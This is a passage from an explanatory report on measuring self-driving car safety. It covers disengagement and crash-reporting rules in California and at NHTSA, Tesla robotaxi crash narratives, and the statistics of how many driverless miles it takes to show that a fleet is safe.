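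Even then, the drivers may grow complacent as the system improves, or come to trust it in situations that once made them nervous. Either change reduces takeovers, so the trend can exaggerate the improvement. One way to check would be to rotate in new drivers who have not had time to get used to the car.

A company can also count only the takeovers that simulation shows were necessary, which removes most of the effect of cautious drivers. In the example above, Companies A and B would each be left with the same ten events. The count then depends on the simulator's assumptions about other people on the road, but some of the error should cancel out if the company compares old and new software under the same assumptions.

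But this leaves few events. At Waymo's 2019 rate of 29 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, a company would have to drive about 6 million more miles to show with reasonable confidence that new software had halved the rate. In the 157,561 miles that Nuro drove in California in the last reporting year, the same rate would produce less than one event. A small program therefore has to choose between counting all takeovers, most of which don't matter, and counting only the important ones, which are too rare to show a trend. It can still study what caused each important one, which is probably more useful than counting them.

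Engineers inside a company can do all this because they know the routes, the instructions and the results of the replays, none of which readers of the public reports knew. Consumer Watchdog found that Waymo and Zoox both had better disengagement rates in 2025 than in 2024. Better software may explain the improvement, but an outsider could not rule out easier streets or drivers who waited longer before taking over.

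### When the seat is empty

If Company A's car drove another 100,000 miles with the same software but no safety driver, it would have its 900 harmless moments, 90 close calls and 10 crashes, but probably no disengagements. Miles per disengagement, which was supposed to show how reliable the car is, would then be infinite, even though the car had started crashing.

The old rule formally covered driverless cars, and its form allowed for a disengagement by a remote operator or a passenger. But a driverless car in difficulty will usually brake, stop or request advice with its ADS still on, and none of these is a disengagement. If a company tests both with and without drivers, combining the two sets of miles would therefore improve its disengagement rate even if its cars were no more reliable.

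Requests for remote assistance and cases where a car stops and cannot continue become more useful measures once nobody can take over, but they don't measure the same thing as disengagements. A safety driver who sees a problem can take over whether or not the software has detected it, while a car requests help only when its software detects that it needs it. Uber's car in Tempe did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before it hit the woman, so a count of its requests for help would have given no warning of that fault.

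Requests for remote help also depend on company policy, as takeovers do. If a company programs its cars to wait 30 seconds instead of five at a blocked lane before contacting an agent, it will record fewer requests because some blockages will clear first, but the cars will also hold up traffic for longer. The companies that Senator Markey questioned do not disclose how many requests their cars make, so outsiders cannot make even a flawed comparison. Stopped cars are easier to count because other people can see them, and California now requires companies to report some of these stops.

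### What California requires instead

The California DMV replaced disengagement reports with several narrower ones. Commenters on its draft had argued that companies were spending effort reporting routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety, and the department agreed, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. In its final explanation, the department wrote that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

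The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* delays the duty to report the following events by 120 days, to late August. Companies file monthly, and what they file depends on their permit.

| Report | Testing permit | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | With a safety driver | The driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the ADS from driving reliably |
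| Vehicle immobilizations | Driverless | The car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and someone must retrieve or drive it |
| Miles traveled | Both, listed separately | Miles each car drives in automated mode on public roads |
| Hard braking | Both | The ADS brakes sharply on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |

A system failure can occur in the ADS or another part of the vehicle, and includes cases where the system can still drive but its performance is "degraded or inhibited". Companies must report every takeover caused by a system failure, even if their own simulations predict that no harm would have resulted.

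Each failure report gives the date, time, coordinates and causes. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* sorts the causes into nine codes, including software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. It has no field for the car's speed, the software version or how close anyone came to being hurt. The department can ask for more information, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event.

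The immobilization reports are more detailed. A company must state how many minutes the car was stuck, what the company tried before sending someone, and how the car was moved. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, stopped on rail tracks, or was stuck within 50 meters of another of the company's cars. These details help to show how a stranded car affects other people, which a count of disengagements cannot do.

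### What the new reports leave out

The change ends a series of reports that goes back to 2014. Comparing Nuro's 244 disengagements with its system failures for 2026 would not measure progress, because many of the 244 may have involved no malfunction. The record also seems to have a gap. Under the old rule, companies would have reported takeovers from December 2025 onward by January 1, 2027, but the new duty began only in late August 2026 and covers fewer takeovers.

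The largest loss under the new rule may be reports of takeovers in which nothing was broken. In Tempe, Uber's sensors detected the woman well before the crash, but the software responded badly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. If the driver had braked in time, the old rule would have covered the takeover, since safe operation clearly required it. Under the new rule, a company could argue that the system had worked as designed, so there was no malfunction to report. The DMV could answer that the car was plainly unable to drive reliably, and its code for other road users' actions suggests that it expects a broad reading. But the company makes the first decision about whether to report, as it did under the old rule.

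Driverless testing has a similar gap. If a sensor fails and the car pulls onto the shoulder by itself, the company doesn't report a system failure, because no safety driver took over, and it doesn't report an immobilization, because the car is not in a travel lane. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes until a remote assistant's advice gets it moving also appears not to count as an immobilization, because nobody retrieved or drove it. But the reporting rule lists a remote assistant's command as one way of moving an immobilized car, so companies may classify such cases differently. They do not have to report how often their cars request remote assistance.

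The two main categories also make it hard to compare a company's record before and after it removes the driver. Its reports stop listing system failures and start listing immobilizations, and neither count can be converted into the other. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment requires a company that later applies to deploy a Level 4 passenger car to submit its test miles, crashes, hard braking and immobilizations along with its safety case. The required data does not include the system failures from its supervised tests, although the department will have received those in the monthly reports and can ask about them.

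Hard braking is the most promising link between the two stages, because companies report it with and without a driver. Braking counts as hard if the ADS slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) while braking at more than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. Companies also report the type of object that triggered the braking, or that the system recognized none, which could help identify cars that brake for no reason.

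But the 35 mph threshold excludes many city streets, and a safety driver who takes over early can prevent a hard-braking event. Hard braking can also be the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. Failing to brake when necessary is more dangerous, and Uber's car in Tempe would have recorded no hard braking.

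## How are crashes recorded, with and without a driver?

Companies file crash reports on the same form nationwide, whether or not anyone is at the wheel, which avoids one weakness of California's disengagement and immobilization reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle safety and recalls, requires the reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and lasts until April 2028. In May 2026 the agency decided to leave the order unchanged for now, and it plans to make it a permanent regulation, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

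### Which crashes companies must report

The order applies only to the companies on its service list, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, suppliers, software developers and fleet operators. It does not require owners of private cars to report.

The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated car can be part of a crash without touching anything. For example, a robotaxi counts as part of the crash if its abrupt braking contributes to the driver behind swerving into a lamppost.

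A crash must be reported only if the automation was on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. This window matters most in supervised tests, where a company could otherwise attribute any crash just after a takeover to the human driver. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), written for NHTSA, analyzes the 1,493 ADS crashes that companies reported between July 2021 and June 2025. In all 156 rear-end crashes of supervised cars whose system was still on, another vehicle hit the test car. In the 21 rear-end crashes where the safety driver had deliberately switched the system off shortly before, the test car hit the vehicle ahead 6 times. These numbers are small, and a clumsy takeover may have caused some of the six. But without the 30-second rule, companies could have left out all six, and supervised cars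 would seem never to have hit another vehicle from behind.

The thresholds are stricter for automated driving systems than for Level 2 driver assistance.

| What happened | ADS | Level 2 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report | Five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report | No report | Five days |
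| More than $1,000 of damage | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| $1,000 of damage or less, and the car hit something or crashed alone | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| $1,000 of damage or less, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report | None |

Each row applies only if no row above it does. The top rows, for serious outcomes, apply whether the injured person or the air bag was in the automated car or another vehicle.

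The reporting period begins when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. It must update a five-day report when it learns something materially new, but it doesn't have to seek out new information. A safety driver who feels a light bump can get out and ask whether anyone is hurt. With nobody aboard, the company relies on its sensors and may hear of an injury only when a claim arrives. Fines for late or missing reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla in August 2025 over crash reports that appeared to be late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

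The form includes the car's speed and movement before the crash, what it collided with, the type of road, the worst alleged injury, which kind of automation was on, and who, if anyone, was responsible for operating the car. NHTSA publishes most of this, but gives only the month of the crash and cuts off the end of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy.

Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative, a free-text account of what happened. These fields are among the most useful for judging the software. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the data fields from before the 2025 amendment, explains that a redaction shows only that the company has made a claim, not that the agency has accepted it.

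### Why a test car can appear in either file

NHTSA publishes the reports every month in two main files, one for automated driving systems (ADS) and one for Level 2 driver assistance. A small third file holds crashes for which the company did not state the type of system. The ADS file includes crashes from supervised tests as well as from driverless cars. Among the light-vehicle crashes that Wiacek analyzed, 1,033 happened with no safety driver and 272 with a safety driver aboard and the system still on at impact.

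The order defines a system that can do all the driving as an ADS "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", and includes prototypes that their makers intend to become such systems. In practice, the file a crash appears in depends on what the company enters as the type of automation engaged, which NHTSA publishes as submitted. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that hosts the data, companies sometimes entered Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2, under earlier versions of the order, and the agency is still working with them to correct this.

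The entry matters a lot for Tesla's Cybercab, which is designed to carry passengers without a steering wheel or pedals. By November 2026 the federal data contained eight Cybercab crashes, all from August and September, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Four happened in Tesla's robotaxi service and four in test cars with a steering wheel and a test driver.

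| File | Place | Speed before the crash | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Austin | 5 mph | Drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a parking lot, with a safety monitor aboard |
| ADS | Austin | Stopped | A reversing vehicle hit its side at a parking lot exit |
| ADS | Austin | Stopped | A pickup truck hit it from behind in traffic |
| ADS | Austin | Up to 3 mph | Crossed a raised concrete edge and a sidewalk and dropped off the curb, with a passenger aboard |
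| Level 2 | Philadelphia | 53 mph | Collision with a car on a highway, injuries unknown |
| Level 2 | Austin | 5 mph | Collision with an SUV, one minor injury treated in a hospital |
| Level 2 | Lehi, Utah | 11 mph | Collision with an SUV at an intersection, one minor injury |
| Level 2 | Tampa | Stopped | Collision with a car, property damage only |

AutoGuide drafted its article with AI and then edited it, but its even split and top speed match those in UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which relies on separate reporting by the website Electrek. Tesla withheld the narratives of all four Level 2 crashes, so nobody outside the company and the agency can tell what the Cybercab did in Philadelphia or whether its driver tried to take over.

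A Cybercab with a steering wheel and a test driver seems to match the prototype in the order's definition closely, which would put its crashes in the ADS file. Tesla could reply that the test cars were running driver-assistance software, with a person always responsible for the driving, and that companies must report the system that was on during the crash rather than the one they hope to build. Seattle's transportation department also described the Cybercabs on its streets as Level 2 cars. It would help to know whether the test cars and the robotaxis run the same software, but companies may withhold the software version.

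The choice of file also changes which crashes the public hears about. None of the four robotaxi crashes injured anyone, and all happened at 5 mph or less. If Tesla had classed those cars as Level 2, it probably wouldn't have had to report any of them. If a test Cybercab scrapes a pole or rolls off a curb in Tampa, Tesla can likewise leave it out. Even the Tampa crash in the table seems too mild for the Level 2 file, so either an air bag went off in one vehicle or Tesla reported more than it had to. So the even split doesn't mean that the two groups of cars crash equally often. A company that tests with safety drivers and reports those tests as ADS, as the order's definition suggests, will show more crashes than one that reports the same tests as Level 2.

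### Tesla's 17 narratives

For most of a year, Tesla also withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes, arguing that competitors could use the details to assess its progress. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that Tesla was the only company in the ADS file to redact every narrative. In May 2026, the narratives of all 17 crashes reported up to then became public after Tesla refiled the reports without the confidentiality claim. The crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026, and all involved Model Y cars in Austin with a safety monitor aboard.

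In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, which was stationary in six of them. In another, a dog ran into the car's bumper. In six, the system itself drove or reversed into something: a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, the bed of a parked tow truck, an electrical pole, and twice a curb, once after a tire had burst. In the remaining two, a remote operator was driving.

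The missing text had misled readers about which vehicle hit the other. In February 2026, after Tesla updated one report to add that someone had gone to a hospital, Fortune (2026) described the event as a right-turn crash "into an SUV" at 2 mph. That was a natural reading of the coded fields, which gave the speed and the type of the other vehicle. The narrative shows that the SUV ran into the Tesla from behind. The Tesla had been waiting to turn right and had crept forward while still yielding.

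The person who sought treatment was the safety monitor. The only other injury in the 17 reports came from a crash into a fence with no passengers aboard, so the injured person was presumably the monitor there too. If both cars had been empty, the same two crashes would have been recorded as property damage. A company that takes its employees out of its cars can therefore report fewer injuries even if the cars crash just as often.

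In both crashes under remote driving, the safety monitor had asked for help with navigation or because the car was stuck. In July 2025 the remote operator drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both speeds were within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey, so the limit kept the damage small but did not prevent the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the monitor was behind the wheel in both cases, but the federal narrative of the January crash states only that a monitor was present. Where the monitor sat matters because a person in the driver's seat could have steered away.

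The federal record of the January crash, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, also shows how the coded fields can mislead. It lists the ADS as "verified engaged", although a person was driving when the car hit the barricade. That fits the 30-second rule, since the system had been on shortly before. But the operator field reads "None", which under NHTSA's earlier field definitions means that no individual was responsible for any part of the driving. Four months later, a remote employee was helping a Tesla out of a dead-end road in Houston when it hit a hidden tree stump. Tesla entered the operator in that crash as "Remote", according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395*. A search of the file for remote operators would therefore find the Houston crash but miss the one in January.

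Narratives also reveal patterns that are missing from the coded fields. In May 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas hit a thin metal chain across a parking lot entrance (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 13781-15399*), eight months after another had done the same in Austin. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, quotes a report of another developer's Level 4 car that hit a hanging chain in a parking lot. The coded fields record these only as slow collisions with objects, but an engineer who read the narratives would suspect that the cars have difficulty detecting thin obstacles.

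Readers cannot study Level 2 crashes this way when Tesla withholds the narratives. An older record, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-10904*, shows a Model Y hitting a fixed object at 65 mph in Los Banos, California, in May 2025. It lists the car's movement and the type of road as unknown, and Tesla redacted the rest. As of November 2026, readers could not learn how a Cybercab crashed at 53 mph, although they could learn how another rolled off a curb at 3 mph.

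### Why crash counts mislead

People have nevertheless used the counts to compare Tesla's robotaxis with human drivers. TechSpot counted nine robotaxi crashes between July and November 2025 over an estimated 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate nine times as high. When the article adjusted for crashes not reported to the police, it put the human figure at one every 200,000 miles, and that change alone lowers the ratio to less than four.

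The crash narratives, released later, make even the lower ratio hard to interpret. In five of the nine crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, including a pedicab that clipped its mirror at a red light and a scooter rider who bumped it and rode off along the sidewalk. Another crash involved the dog, and another the remote operator and the fence. In the other two, the software drove the car into the chain and the trailer hitch, respectively. Many human drivers would not report events like these to the police. The record of the January barricade crash lists no investigating agency, and a human driver who scraped a fender there at 9 mph might never have appeared in any crash statistics.

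Counting only the two crashes in which a robotaxi hit something would be just as misleading. The human figure includes crashes in which a driver was hit while waiting at a red light, so if such crashes are excluded for robotaxis, they must be excluded for people too. An automated car can also contribute to a crash in which another vehicle hits it, because it may surprise the driver behind by stopping without an obvious reason or by creeping forward and then hesitating. The safety monitors further complicate the comparison, since they may have prevented some crashes by stopping the car.

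Across the whole ADS file, the automated car was usually the one hit. Wiacek found that it was standing still in 63% of the crashes without a safety driver and in 58% of those with a safety driver and the system still on. In same-direction sideswipes, the other vehicle hit the automated car 94% of the time. About a quarter of the driverless cars hit in this way were picking up passengers, and none of the supervised cars were. Espeland describes typical cases in which a rider opened a rear door into the path of a passing car. Such crashes reflect the job the car was doing, and a supervised test without passengers would not reveal the risk of them, however good the car's software.

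The largest gap in the files is mileage. The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive or how many they operate, so crash rates can't be calculated from the files alone. In Wiacek's analysis, cars without a safety driver were involved in 5% of 65 light-vehicle crashes in 2021 and 89% of 434 in the first half of 2025. That rise would have occurred even if driverless cars had become much safer, because companies were removing drivers and expanding their fleets. NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year from now on. The mileage has to come from the companies, and it may not cover the same trips as the crash reports. Tesla's published figure for driverless miles, for example, leaves out trips with a safety monitor, while the ADS file includes crashes on those trips.

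Crash trends that span June 2025 are also unreliable, because the current version of the order no longer covers minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car. NHTSA introduced the $1,000 threshold largely to filter out crashes in which the automated car was standing still. A company's crash count, and the share of its crashes in which its car was hit, could therefore fall that summer without any change in its driving. Consumer Reports, the consumer testing organization, welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticized the agency for removing some reporting duties and doing little about companies that under-report.

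NHTSA replies that it never meant the order to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It uses the reports as an early warning of defects and can ask for mileage once it investigates. For example, it opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer with an estimated 200 cars, based on 16 crash reports from Dallas and Austin, one of them involving an injury. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid something in the road. NHTSA could decide that several similar failures in a small fleet warranted investigation without knowing the crash rate, but the public would need that rate to compare the safety of Avride's cars with that of Tesla's or a human driver.

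### Dangerous driving that never becomes a crash

A robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus, block a fire engine or miss a cyclist by inches without the company having to file a federal crash report. The company must report a near miss only if the robotaxi contributes to a crash involving others. For example, it must file a report if another driver swerves to avoid a badly driven robotaxi and hits a lamppost, but not if the driver regains control. When commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect near misses, the agency declined because of the extra work for companies. It said it also relies on complaints and news reports.

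Those sources do catch some events. CBS News reported that NHTSA contacted Tesla, weeks after the company launched its Austin service, about videos of its robotaxis braking erratically and driving on the wrong side of the road. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* describes how driverless cars have also drawn the agency's attention around construction zones, school buses and emergency scenes, in cases that need not involve a collision. But a video exists only if somebody was filming, and it doesn't show how often the same thing happens unseen.

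As a partial remedy, California has since July 2026 let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation with no driver to ticket. An illegal pass can now leave an official record even without a collision. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that the new rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and allow penalties when a car drives through an active emergency zone. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, told CBS that this was the only way to force companies to do better. State Senator Dave Cortese, who wants stricter rules for remote operators, doubted that it would change much in the short term.

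Police can issue a notice only if an officer learns of the violation, and the notices don't cover Tesla's robotaxis in Texas. They also leave out close calls in which the car breaks no traffic law, such as braking for a pedestrian with only inches to spare. Like the federal crash counts, they have to be read alongside mileage. A company with more notices than its rival may have cars that drive worse, or it may have more cars in the parts of San Francisco where the police are watching.

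## How many driverless miles does it take to show anything?

A new driverless program usually starts with no serious crashes, because they are rare even among bad drivers. In 2013 Americans drove about 92 million miles for every road death. Driving 100,000 miles without a death therefore shows almost nothing about a fleet's death rate, though it may show something about its rate of lesser crashes. How much it shows depends on how many such crashes a human driver would have had over the same distance.

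### The rule of three

Suppose that crashes of some kind happen independently of one another, at a steady average rate of λ per mile. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of having none is

P(no crashes) = e^(−λn),

where e is about 2.718 and λn is the expected number of crashes. If we expect one crash, the chance of a clean record is 37%. If we expect two it is 14%, and if we expect three it is 5%.

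If a car has driven n miles without a crash, its true crash rate is probably not much above 3/n crashes per mile, because at any higher rate it would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of driving that far without one. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit. After a million crash-free miles, the limit is three crashes per million miles. The true rate could be much lower, since a car with a tenth of that rate would most likely have produced the same record.

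With no crashes, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is 3 divided by the miles driven. A crash raises that limit, but the earlier miles still count. The 3 becomes 4.74 after one crash, 6.30 after two and 10.5 after five.

### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The human rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. (The report treats each mile as a separate trial that either involves a death or doesn't, which gives the same number for events this rare.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

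Even a car much safer than a human driver could fail this test. If its true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, we would still expect 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, so the chance of seeing no deaths would be only 55%.

Showing that a car is somewhat better than people takes far more driving, because the tester has to distinguish two similar numbers that both vary by chance. If a car's death rate were 20% below the human one, we would expect 3 deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with the car over 275 million miles, which are too close to tell apart. Over 5 billion miles we would expect 54 and 43. The car's count would typically vary by six or seven either way, so the test would detect the improvement about half the time. More miles help because the expected gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation grows only with their square root. Kalra and Paddock calculated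 that the car would have to drive 11 billion miles for the test to detect the improvement 80% of the time. An improvement of 5% would require 215 billion miles.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to test a car's injury rate. The national rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car was no worse than that. If its injury rate were actually 20% lower, 161 million miles of driving would usually be enough to show the improvement.

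Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting their cars on sale. Fleets have since grown far beyond the hundred cars they imagined. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months and 11 billion in 56 years. But most of these are commercial miles. A company that needs hundreds of millions of miles to confirm its cars are safe has to put the public at risk while it collects them.

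### What 50,000 miles can show

A test stage of 50,000 miles, a length taken from California's permit rules, is at the other extreme. Waymo publishes a human benchmark for San Francisco of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, based on police reports from surface streets and adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.34 injury crashes per 50,000 miles.

| Injury crash rate compared with human drivers | Expected in 50,000 miles | Chance of a clean record |
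|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.17 | 85% |
| The same | 0.34 | 71% |
| Twice | 0.67 | 51% |
| Five times | 1.68 | 19% |
| Nine times | 3.02 | 5% |

A clean record at this distance rules out only systems at least about nine times worse than human drivers. It does little to distinguish a car twice as safe as a human driver from one twice as dangerous. If ten companies each tested a car as safe as the average driver, about seven would finish with clean records, and readers would be tempted to rank them above the other three.

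Bad results are somewhat more informative. An average driver has a 29% chance of at least one injury crash in this distance, so a single crash proves little. The chance of two or more is under 5%, so a short test stage can expose a very bad system, even though it can't show that a system is good.

The same 50,000 miles mean even less on safer roads. The benchmark for Phoenix is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, which gives an average driver a 91% chance of a clean record. A developer who wants to show that its car is no worse than people needs the following distances without a single crash of the type in question:

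| City | Human injury crashes per million miles | Clean miles needed | Human serious-injury crashes per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 450,000 | 0.39 | 7.7 million |
| Austin | 3.25 | 920,000 | 0.17 | 18 million |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.5 million | 0.10 | 30 million |

Common crashes take fewer miles to count than rare ones, but they are an unreliable guide to how often the rare ones happen, because the ratio between the two varies. For human drivers, Waymo's benchmarks imply one serious-injury crash for every 17 injury crashes in San Francisco, 19 in Austin and 29 in Atlanta. There is no reason to expect software to match any of these ratios. A car that brakes well for traffic but misjudges pedestrians at night could have very few injury crashes, with an unusually large share of them serious.

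### Tesla's 3.11 million miles

Tesla reported in October 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 3.11 million miles without a safety monitor and had injured nobody. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), they drove those miles between January 22 and October 18, and 2.12 million of them, about two-thirds, were in Austin. No air bag had gone off, and no robotaxi had hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

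The upper limit is 3 ÷ 3.11, or 0.96 injury crashes per million miles. That is less than a third of the Austin benchmark of 3.25. But the same mileage is much weaker evidence about rarer outcomes.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers in 3.11 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo's Austin benchmark) | 10.1 | Under 0.01% |
| Air bag going off (Tesla's estimate) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
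| Pedestrian or cyclist hit (Tesla's estimate) | 0.52 | 59% |
| Serious injury (Waymo's Austin benchmark) | 0.53 | 59% |
| Death (national rate for 2013) | 0.03 | 97% |

Luck is not a plausible explanation for the absence of injury crashes. Tesla's own estimate is that human drivers would have had 9.1 over the same distance, slightly fewer than the estimate in the table, and even then the chance of having none is about one in 9,000. The record provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, because an average driver would more likely than not have had none either. The upper limit on the serious-injury rate is 0.96, more than five times the human benchmark of 0.17.

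Tesla had made a similar claim in July with much less evidence. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that there had been "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At the Austin benchmark, a human driver would have a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* (2026) used a lower benchmark and put the chance at 35%. Its warning that one crash "resets the clock" is overstated, because one crash raises the required mileage by about 58%.

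The October figure also depends on what Tesla counts. To its credit, Tesla includes crashes in which a remote operator was helping or driving. But it counts an injury only if the robotaxi was in the first contact of the crash. Tesla says it left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to the hospital. Waymo's method would count that crash because it includes any crash in which the car is hit and someone is hurt, whoever was at fault.

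Adding that one crash raises the upper limit from 0.96 to 1.5 per million, still under half the benchmark. If Tesla had had four such crashes, the upper limit would still be below 3.25, but a fifth would push it above. The injury result therefore holds even if a few crashes were excluded, but outsiders need the full list to know how many were.

Tesla's report may also miss some injury claims, because Tesla published it on October 21, three days after the period ended, and claims can take longer than that to arrive. In the final week, its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin alone, 14% of the total. Waymo publishes its figures about three months after each quarter ends, according to Lambert.

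Tesla's driverless mileage leaves out trips with a safety monitor and, according to AutoGuide, the Cybercabs that the company tests with steering wheels. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains that it also leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law still requires a safety driver. Tesla is right to exclude these miles. But the company also decides when and where to remove the monitor, and if it keeps monitors wherever it trusts the software least, the driverless miles will come from the easier part of its driving.

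Tesla's routes and hours are another reason for caution, because human drivers probably crash less under those conditions than in Waymo's Austin benchmark. The benchmark excludes freeways, but it reflects the parts of the city where Waymo drives, at the hours when people drive there. AutoGuide describes Tesla's service as confined to low-speed streets and parking lots. Reuters, as quoted by Live in the Future, reported that in several newer cities the cars stayed in quieter neighborhoods outside the center. In early September the service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

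No injury crashes were counted, so the injury result would be overturned only if human drivers on Tesla's routes had fewer than 0.96 per million miles, about half the Phoenix benchmark. That seems unlikely, but nobody has published a benchmark for those routes. Low speeds also make severe injuries less likely whoever is driving, so the table's figure of 0.53 serious-injury crashes is probably too high. If so, the absence of such crashes is even weaker evidence of safety.

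Tesla's cars have driven few miles outside the usual conditions. They drove 113,000 miles in the rain, which puts the upper limit on their injury crash rate there at 27 per million miles, eight times the Austin benchmark for all weather. In Miami they drove 46,262 miles, less than the 50,000-mile test stage.

On December 2 Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this total includes supervised driving. Even if all the miles were driverless and free of serious injuries, the upper limit on the serious-injury rate would be 0.3 per million miles, still above the Austin benchmark of 0.17.

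### What an update does to old miles

The Poisson model works even if some miles are more dangerous than others. If a fleet drives a tenth of its miles in the rain, and rain triples the risk, the model can use the average rate over all the fleet's miles. But the mix of roads, weather and traffic has to stay the same, and so does the software.

A new type of road breaks this assumption. If Tesla's robotaxis started using freeways, their 3.11 million miles on surface streets would not be direct evidence of how well they merge at 65 mph. The company would have to start a separate count for freeways, with an upper limit that is very high at first. The earlier miles would still count for surface streets, as long as the software hadn't changed to handle freeways.

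Software updates are harder to judge because they affect every street at once. Teslarati reports that Tesla describes version 15 of its driving software as a new architecture with roughly ten times as many parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training. On a strict reading, once the cars run that version, the 3.11 million miles are evidence about the previous version. The new version may well be safer, but an update can also fix ten common faults and introduce a rare, deadly one. The cars could then have fewer crashes for months before the new fault caused one.

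Restarting the mile count with each release is feasible for some outcomes. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's whole fleet would need less than a day to cover the 450,000 clean miles for injury crashes in San Francisco. The average human benchmark for serious injuries across its cities is 0.21 per million miles, which calls for 14 million clean miles, or almost four weeks of driving. For deaths, Waymo would have to keep a single software version in use for 16 months. It can therefore check quickly whether a release has made injuries much more common, but it will probably have replaced the software long before it could learn the same about deaths. A program that drives 50,000 miles between releases covers too few to check even for injuries.

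Discarding all the old miles is too strict, though, because most releases leave much of the system unchanged. Insurers face this problem when they price coverage for a new city or a new release. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calls each release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk." Jang proposes estimating a city's crash rate as a weighted average of its own rate and the rate elsewhere, giving the city's own record more weight as its miles accumulate. The model treats software versions similarly.

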